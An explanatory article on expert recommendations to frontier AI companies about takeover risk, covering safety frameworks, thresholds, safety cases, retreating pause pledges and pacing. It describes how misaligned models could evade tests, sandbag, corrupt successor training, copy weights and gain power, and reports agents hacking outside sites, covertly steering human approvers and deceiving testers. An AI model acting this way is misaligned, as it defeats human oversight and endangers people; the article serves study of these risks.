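# What safety experts recommend AI companies do about AI takeover and human extinction

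## AI takeover, extinction and the part companies play

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems irreversibly gain decisive power over human affairs against people's will. Some AI researchers believe that a takeover could end in human extinction. The systems that worry them come from a few frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies decide what to train, how to test it and what to let it do, so researchers who want to prevent a takeover address much of their advice to them.

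The advice differs mainly in how much it asks a company to give up. Many experts want companies to strengthen their safeguards as their AI becomes more dangerous. They recommend that each company publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Other experts recommend pacing, a deliberate slowdown in capability gains to give safety work time to keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined them in 2026. Others want companies to halt all work towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) until someone can show that it is safe.

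### What people could lose

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Takeover is its extreme form. Researchers disagree about how lasting the loss has to be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the phrase for situations with "no clear path to regaining control", whether AI systems undermined the controls or people passively gave them up. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguish three grades. A "deviation" does some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction.

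People could lose control permanently without going extinct. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists dystopia and the complete marginalisation of humanity among the outcomes that could last indefinitely. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count a permanent dystopia, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a comparison with chimpanzees, which have no say in what happens to them even though no single human or institution rules the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could also cause enough disruption to leave people unable to steer events, even with no machine in charge.

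These distinctions are of limited importance to a company. Extinction and permanent subjection would result from almost all the same steps, so largely the same decisions could lead to either.

### From a training run to a takeover

The route to takeover starts in training, when developers score a model's outputs and adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to improve the scores. They do not write its goals by hand. A "goal" here is whatever the system's behaviour steers towards, and the system need not be conscious to have one. Researchers call a model aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) give two reasons to expect misalignment even from well-meaning developers: the reward usually fails to capture everything they want, and the training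 data never cover every situation. Carlsmith illustrates the second problem with a maze. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to find green arrows, and when someone moves the arrow it will ignore the exit. A wrong goal becomes dangerous once a system can plan, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.

At this stage, a company decides what to build. It could train a narrower system. As Carlsmith points out, a system skilled at one kind of science but bad at hacking and persuasion seems much less dangerous, and about as useful for curing cancer. The company could also delay a training run until alignment research has caught up. But companies have a commercial reason to do otherwise, because customers want general systems that can run long projects.

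The company then tests the model, but the tests can miss the flaw. Evading a test takes little intelligence. Carlsmith retells a small experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria in which simulated organisms did it through selection alone. Ofria wanted to limit the organisms' replication rate, so his program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, they evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, and some of them passed. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that current models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. They also report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production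 models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

The company has to decide what it will accept as proof that a system is safe. It can treat a clean test result as permission to go ahead, or it can require a safety case, a more demanding standard that calls for a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The company can also publish a risk report assessing the danger its models pose and how well its safeguards work. And it can bring in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access who could contradict that report.

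Next the model gets access and autonomy, usually inside the company first. Companies' use of models in their own work, called internal deployment, has grown very large. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. The company estimated that its models led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues, who collected these figures from the companies' own publications, worry most that the agents are working on the next model. When AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. A misaligned agent doing this work could tamper with its successor's training or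 sabotage the tests. This would create a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the flaw and is more able to act on it.

A company controls this step more directly than any other because it grants the system's permissions. Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the permissions it needs for the task. Pistillo and colleagues name decisions that companies could reserve for people, such as approving a costly training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. Human approval may offer little protection by itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting. One remedy they suggest is to plant flawed proposals and count how many the human approvers reject.

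With enough access, a misaligned system could begin to gather resources. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy themselves across server networks as computer worms do. They add that a system could gain influence without scheming if companies and governments, under pressure to cut costs, hand it over. Carlsmith is more cautious about how far a power-seeking system would get, because chip factories cost billions of dollars, laboratories are hard to hide, and the defenders would have AI tools of their own. In 2026, agents from the leading companies attempted to hack government websites and outside firms. These incidents all began in internal deployment, and Pistillo and colleagues class them as bounded, meaning that people could still contain them. They are good evidence that agents will act outside their limits, but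 much weaker evidence that agents could build up lasting power.

The company decisions that matter at this point are about security. Anyone who has the model weights can run the model, so a company has to guard against outsiders stealing them and the model itself copying them. It also decides whether agents being tested can reach the internet and how much computing power they can use without approval.

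In the last step, people try to reverse the takeover and fail. If a system has enough hidden copies, removing it might require shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer, to use Carlsmith's example. Even without hating people, AI systems could cause extinction through weapons used in a conflict with those who resist, or through enough indifference to the food, water and air that people need. Carlsmith thinks human efforts at correction might well succeed, but in 2022 he put the chance of the whole sequence ending in catastrophe by 2070 at above 10%. A company's last useful decisions come before this point, and they are to keep a working means of shutdown and to treat an early incident as evidence about its training methods. Fixing only the symptom can make matters worse, because a developer who penalises a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that someone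 would catch.

### Why the extreme outcome changes the advice

Engineers normally make technology safe by learning from its failures, as they did with plane crashes. After an AI takeover, nobody would be in a position to investigate. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking AI with an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. The building that stores such a virus should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, even though a bridge need not. Some researchers reply that there will be smaller failures to learn from. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. The 2026 incidents show that people have now noticed it. Carlsmith worries about what happens next, because more capable systems will be better at predicting which behaviour gets caught. If visible failures then became rarer, a company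 would struggle to tell whether its models were safer or just better at concealment.

Severity of this kind also makes small probabilities matter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) puts the point in the ordinary terms of risk analysis: an unlikely event can deserve as much worry as a likely one if its consequences are bad enough. And companies take the gamble repeatedly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten successive model generations each carry an independent 1% chance of catastrophe. Humanity comes through only if all ten go well, and the chance of that is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%. The total risk is therefore

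1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

The risk from each generation would have to be about 0.1% to keep the total across ten generations near 1%. A company that assesses one model at a time would find a 1% risk ten times and might never add them up.

The total depends on the assumption that the models' risks are independent. If the ten models share a training method, and the danger depends entirely on whether that method is sound, then all ten are safe or unsafe together and the total stays at 1%. Learning also lowers the total. If each generation were half as risky as the one before, it would be about 2%. The misalignment cycle raises the total, because a flaw in one model makes a flaw in the next more likely, and the later model is more capable. If the risk started at 1% and grew by a fifth with each generation, the total would be about 23%. Much of the disagreement over what companies should do is about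 which of these patterns is closest to the truth.

A misaligned model could break out of its test environment or corrupt its successor before any customer has used it, so safety checks can't wait until shortly before release, as they can with most products. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and found that governance of that use was apparently absent. Public release exposes a model to scrutiny, and companies often fix problems once outsiders have seen them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no such outside check on internal use. Advice on preventing a takeover therefore focuses on the training run and the first day of internal use, and less on the launch date.

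The people at risk also have not agreed to the risk. A company that goes ahead collects the profit and prestige, while everyone alive shares the danger. Carlsmith likens this to carbon emissions, which can make sense for the emitter and still be bad for the world. The comparison has limits, because AI executives and their families would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason for care that an oil company lacks, though a much smaller one than humanity as a whole has. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which takes the standpoint of developers and their executives, lists losses such as revenue, reputation, legal standing and control over the company's own codebase. A company could manage all of those well and still impose a risk on outsiders that they would refuse if asked. This is why so much of the advice calls for outside assessors and for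 putting the burden of proof on the developer.

Finally, no single company controls the total risk. If safety work is slow or makes a model less useful, a careful company may lose ground to a careless one. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a choice between building unsafe systems and falling behind. In the illustration above, five companies that each built ten such models would create a combined risk of about 39.5%. If one of the five stopped, the risk would fall only to about 33%, assuming the other four carried on as before. But they might slow down in response or speed up to fill the gap, so advice to a single company depends on a guess about how its rivals will react.

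### How the subject reached companies

Researchers had set out much of this reasoning by 2021, and it became a public matter for the companies in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and it objected to leaving decisions about these risks to "unelected tech leaders". It has gathered 31,810 signatures. The institute's newsletter listed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder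 Steve Wozniak among the early signatories.

Two months later, tech leaders themselves signed a warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, names among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic, together with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Leaders of Meta had not signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field. Some observers were suspicious of companies that advertised the deadliness of their own product, and the Los Angeles Times, in the full headline of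 *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Whatever the motive, the signatures affected later argument because the heads of three leading laboratories had publicly accepted that extinction was a risk worth planning for, although the statement contained no plan for them to accept.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the economist and psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They warned that an irreversible loss of control over AI could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity", and estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They said developers should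 have to show that their systems are safe, using safety cases like those that aviation and medical-device companies already prepare. Governments, they said, should be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. Until such rules existed, they wanted major companies to make detailed "if-then" commitments, stating which safety measures they would take if they found specific dangerous capabilities in their models.

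## Tying development to safeguards at set danger levels

Many safety experts accept that a company may continue building more capable AI as long as its safeguards keep up with what its models can do. Bengio and colleagues asked for if-then commitments based on this idea, and companies write them into their safety frameworks.

People can support this position without agreeing on how likely a takeover is. A researcher who puts the chance at one in three and another who puts it at one in ten thousand can both support a rule that a model able to do its developers' research must not run without close monitoring. The rule places almost no burden on a company until such models arrive, which may take decades, and if they arrive next year, the company already knows what it has promised to do. A general slowdown is harder for a sceptic to accept because its restrictions would begin now.

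The other main argument is that companies should set these conditions early. A company that waits for a finished model before deciding what would be too dangerous has already spent the money on training, and its customers expect a product. A condition written two years earlier, before anyone had a launch to protect, is harder to argue away. Anthropic (2026), looking back on the first two and a half years of its framework, called this an "internal forcing function". Because staff had to treat safeguards as launch requirements, they built increasingly accurate classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

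### From a named threat to a decision

A framework starts with a specific account of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The company then identifies the ability that would make this threat real and sets a capability threshold there. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to give significant help with a chemical or biological weapon to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. The threshold for misaligned AI also depends on how the model is used. A model crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is good enough at acting alone and at subterfuge that serious sabotage is plausible.

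The company then tests its models, usually starting with quick automated tests and moving on to slower work, such as expert probing or laboratory trials, if the scores are high. Google DeepMind sets an alert level for its early tests to warn it before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a refusal could hide an ability that a determined attacker would bring out.

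If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the safeguards it chose for that threshold. Some keep outsiders from stealing the weights or misusing the model. Others limit what the model itself can do, for example by restricting its access, reviewing the code it writes and monitoring its work. If the company can't put the safeguards in place, it delays the release, further training or both. Without this last step, a framework is only a plan to improve safeguards as fast as the company can manage.

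Testing has proved harder than the early frameworks assumed. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a weapons threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards. A framework should handle doubt this way, but the approach worked partly because the safeguards were practical to apply.

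### Automated AI research in three frameworks

All three leading companies have a threshold for AI that can do AI research, the ability that makes recursive self-improvement possible. They measure this ability differently, and they differ more on what happens once a model has it.

Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. A doubled pace means two years' progress in one. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain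 in all. Two such years in one would bring a gain of

9 × 9 = 81.

This is a much stricter test than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "AI Self-improvement" alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI will deploy a model that reaches the "High" level only with sufficient safeguards, and has said it will pause training if a model reaches "Critical". For self-improvement, one sign of Critical is progress between model generations at five times the earlier speed, sustained for several months. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this comes too late. At that speed, OpenAI would make almost three years of progress in seven months before learning that it should have stopped. The essay also criticises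 OpenAI for leaving "several months" and "generational improvement" undefined, and for not using external evaluators when it assessed GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. It proposes that OpenAI stop when an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two months. That rule would be easier to check, though a model could do very long tasks without speeding up research by any particular amount.

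The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, covers automated research and misalignment in one section, with "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research and a separate level for "Stealth and Situational Awareness". Stealth is the ability to act without people noticing, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test. Combining the two subjects makes sense, given the danger of a misalignment cycle. Google DeepMind's commitment to stop is weaker than OpenAI's, since in 2025 it wrote only that it "might" pause deployment or development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the newest version's stronger security standard but criticizes its section on governance as thin and its thresholds as still dependent on internal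 judgement. The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) could not tell which body inside the company, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

Anthropic's threshold has been tested hardest in practice. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company argues that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement. The change is defensible, but it made the threshold harder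 to reach as the company was approaching it.

In August Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In Anthropic's example, that means a 76-fold yearly gain instead of an 81-fold one, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

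Anthropic announced its next decision on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about a trend. There is also a good reason to rely on expectations, because benchmark scores reveal a speed-up only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier amendment that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the company has not disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration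 it expects from them. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that the company gathers a lot of data but ultimately makes such decisions on "vibes". He thinks that this usually produces good decisions, but he disputes the one on Mythos 5.2, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as 3.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical development work and uses AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews. The industry recommendations are far more demanding, and Anthropic does not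 promise to meet them alone. They say a developer should make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by a leading state nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

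### Making the case that a misaligned model is safe enough

To show that users can't misuse a model, a company can hire people to attack its safeguards and count how often they succeed. Misalignment is harder to rule out, because the model itself may be the adversary and may have learned how the company tests it. Anthropic thinks a developer that reaches the threshold for misaligned AI should argue that its systems will not carry out sabotage that causes "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The wording covers acts that do no visible harm at the time, such as corrupting the training of a successor model.

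Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what such an argument contains. It deals separately with misalignment that the company has already seen, hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and hidden misalignment that is pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. For any of these to end in catastrophe, the model must have the flaw, the flaw must lead it to attempt something seriously harmful, and the safeguards must fail. The total risk is then roughly the sum, over the kinds of misalignment, of

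P(flaw) × P(harmful attempt, given the flaw) × P(safeguards fail, given the attempt).

Known misalignment is certain to be present, so Anthropic argues that the flaws it has seen would do little harm and that its safeguards would probably catch the rest. Hidden, pervasive misalignment is the kind most likely to lead to a takeover. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have such a flaw, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did, so most of the reassurance has to come from evidence that the flaw is absent. If, for illustration, "somewhat likely" means 60% and a model with this flaw would certainly attempt serious harm, the chance of the flaw could be no more than 0.25% (0.1% ÷ 0.4) to keep the risk at 0.1%.

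That evidence comes from Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce a misaligned model, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each supports a verdict of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the company combines them into "very unlikely". This would be reasonable if the lines of evidence were independent, but they are partly dependent, because a model that concealed its aims well could pass the alignment tests, and the good record of earlier models is based largely on tests of the same kind.

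So the argument depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Testers can check for these by giving a model every help and encouragement to carry out long, complicated deceptions. If it still fails, it probably could not carry them out outside a test. By contrast, an argument that a model would choose not to misuse an ability has to cover situations that testers cannot stage, including a real opportunity to gain lasting power. It also has to hold for a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them.

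The two kinds of evidence are not fully separate, because a model could fail tests on purpose. Anthropic (2025) considered this problem in its first sabotage report, which assessed Claude Opus 4. It relied mainly on the model's weakness at highly complex tasks and at deception, but it considered whether deception could be distorting this evidence and said it was not highly confident that the tests had drawn out the model's full abilities. Anthropic's later *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 relied more on evidence about the model's goals, but still depended on a claim that the model could not undermine the tests of those goals.

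The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities gets weaker with each generation, so a company that relies on it needs another argument ready in time. Anthropic allows a developer's first safety case to "rely heavily on capability limitations" but wants later cases to rely more on monitoring, internal restrictions and evidence about the model's tendencies. So far, though, the company has become less confident. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low, because of incidents during its cybersecurity tests.

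A risk report is broader than a safety case, and a company can publish one without establishing that its models are safe. Anthropic commits to assessing the danger and explaining whether the benefits of its models justify it. If the risk is high across the industry, the company may argue that its own models add little to the danger that rivals' models pose anyway, but the chief executive, the board and an independent trust must then all approve the report. A risk report could therefore conclude that the danger is serious and that the company will proceed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The conclusion could still be true, but the report fell short of the standard for a safety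 case.

### The pledge to halt and its retreat

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the scheme in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". A developer would state which capabilities its current protections could handle, and would pause before exceeding those capabilities until the protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that same month at an international AI summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

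AI companies made firm promises at first but later added exceptions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. By 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without comparable ones. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model of more than "medium risk", would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind made parts of its framework conditional on other companies adopting them too.

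On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its general pledge to halt, but it still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors on a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, although Anthropic thinks such a race is likely enough to prepare for. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

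Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. It had hoped that thresholds would create agreement about the danger, but the tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments. Governments had been slow to act and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards that later thresholds might require are also beyond any one company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The familiar worry about losing ground to careless rivals underlies these reasons, and Anthropic adds that a company that falls behind also loses its ability to do safety research.

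In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached a danger threshold. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks generally. The panel advised Anthropic to restore its pledge. One panel member, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that the panel includes several prominent researchers who share its concerns. That is a reason to be cautious about the panel's grades and its view of the companies' motives, but it hardly affects the finding about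 the pledges, which anyone can check against the published policies and which Anthropic's own explanation confirms.

Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its promise vary in strength. Ambiguous tests explain why thresholds failed to win over governments, but they do not justify the withdrawal. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a reason for caution, and Anthropic treated it as one in 2025. The impossibility of meeting the security standard is a stronger reason. A promise to continue only after meeting a standard that nobody can meet is in effect a promise to stop, and a company should know that when it makes the promise. A defender of the original pledge could answer that stopping in such a case was the purpose. Anthropic's case therefore depends mainly on the argument about competition, which in turn depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic paused. In its favour, the company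 revised the policy openly before reaching the higher levels. It also refused to define the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, because it considered that contrary to the spirit of the policy.

The change still removes much of what made this position attractive. Setting the conditions for stopping in advance helps only if companies still follow them when doing so hurts their business. At Anthropic, crossing the threshold for automated research now leads mainly to more security work, monitoring and disclosure. These are useful, but a company could do all of them while its models became steadily more dangerous.

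### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies do sometimes hold back. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was already strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards throughout training, partly in response to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

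The clearer case came on 28 September, when Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

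The decision is evidence that a leading company will give up a planned launch over a model's behaviour, even without an outside order. It also shows why alignment standards are useful alongside capability thresholds, since a model can become less trustworthy without crossing any new threshold of ability. But OpenAI gave up fairly little, because a replacement was on sale within weeks, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do if fixing the problem took a year and rivals kept going. The reported decision was also about release, and shelving a product does not by itself prevent a company from using the model internally or training the next one. The Future of Life Institute panel had already advised OpenAI to assess the risks before deploying a model widely inside the company, and to take away its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers.

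## Slowing the pace of frontier development

Safeguards tied to danger levels protect people only if a company can build them before its models reach the next level. Supporters of pacing fear that AI is advancing too fast for that, so they want companies to keep building models but make them more capable more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

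On paper, safety frameworks already slow development, because a company that lacks the required safeguards has to wait until it has them. But the leading companies have weakened their promises to wait, largely because they fear falling behind rivals. Pacing is partly meant to solve that problem by getting companies to slow down together.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The main argument for pacing is that AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation. If each generation arrives sooner than the last, safety researchers have less time to study a model before its successor replaces it. AI can help them work faster too, but an outside review or a new law still takes months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that people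 might be more likely to lose control of systems that can fully build their own successors.

The evidence for the speed-up is good, though it is less clear how much of it comes from AI. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August, but an agent's day may achieve much less than a person's. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 is more relevant, because it concerns the pace of research rather than the amount of effort. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives AI less credit. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) improved much faster in 2026, but that the company attributes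 this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation.

Pachocki favours slowing down anyway, because he thinks AI could lead to a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He cites a precedent in mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. After it upgraded one model, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another. In a September essay quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If research can speed up as abruptly as mathematics did, a company that doesn't plan a slowdown until it sees the acceleration will probably be too late.

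Amodei's other reason is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

He did not support the pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for in 2023, because he thinks researchers would have learned little from the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger.

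### What the employees asked for

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI may soon advance faster than people can understand or control it, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing down together. The signatories' only request is that the US government support international work on the technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

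The letter's signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. Some news reports missed this, including ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), which described the letter as a call for a coordinated slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks leaving out that demand was one of the letter's best choices, because people could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed while saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. The letter is therefore strong evidence that many insiders think they may need a way to slow development, but it reveals little about how many would slow down today.

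The number of signatories soon rose from 1,171 to 1,224. They included Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI signed. An early tally reproduced by thezvi, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google's AI divisions. Senior staff signed at a much higher rate.

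OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous work. But it said a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to agree, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement but added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

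### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei went further than the statement and called for a slowdown to begin. His plan has three steps, which companies need not take strictly in order.

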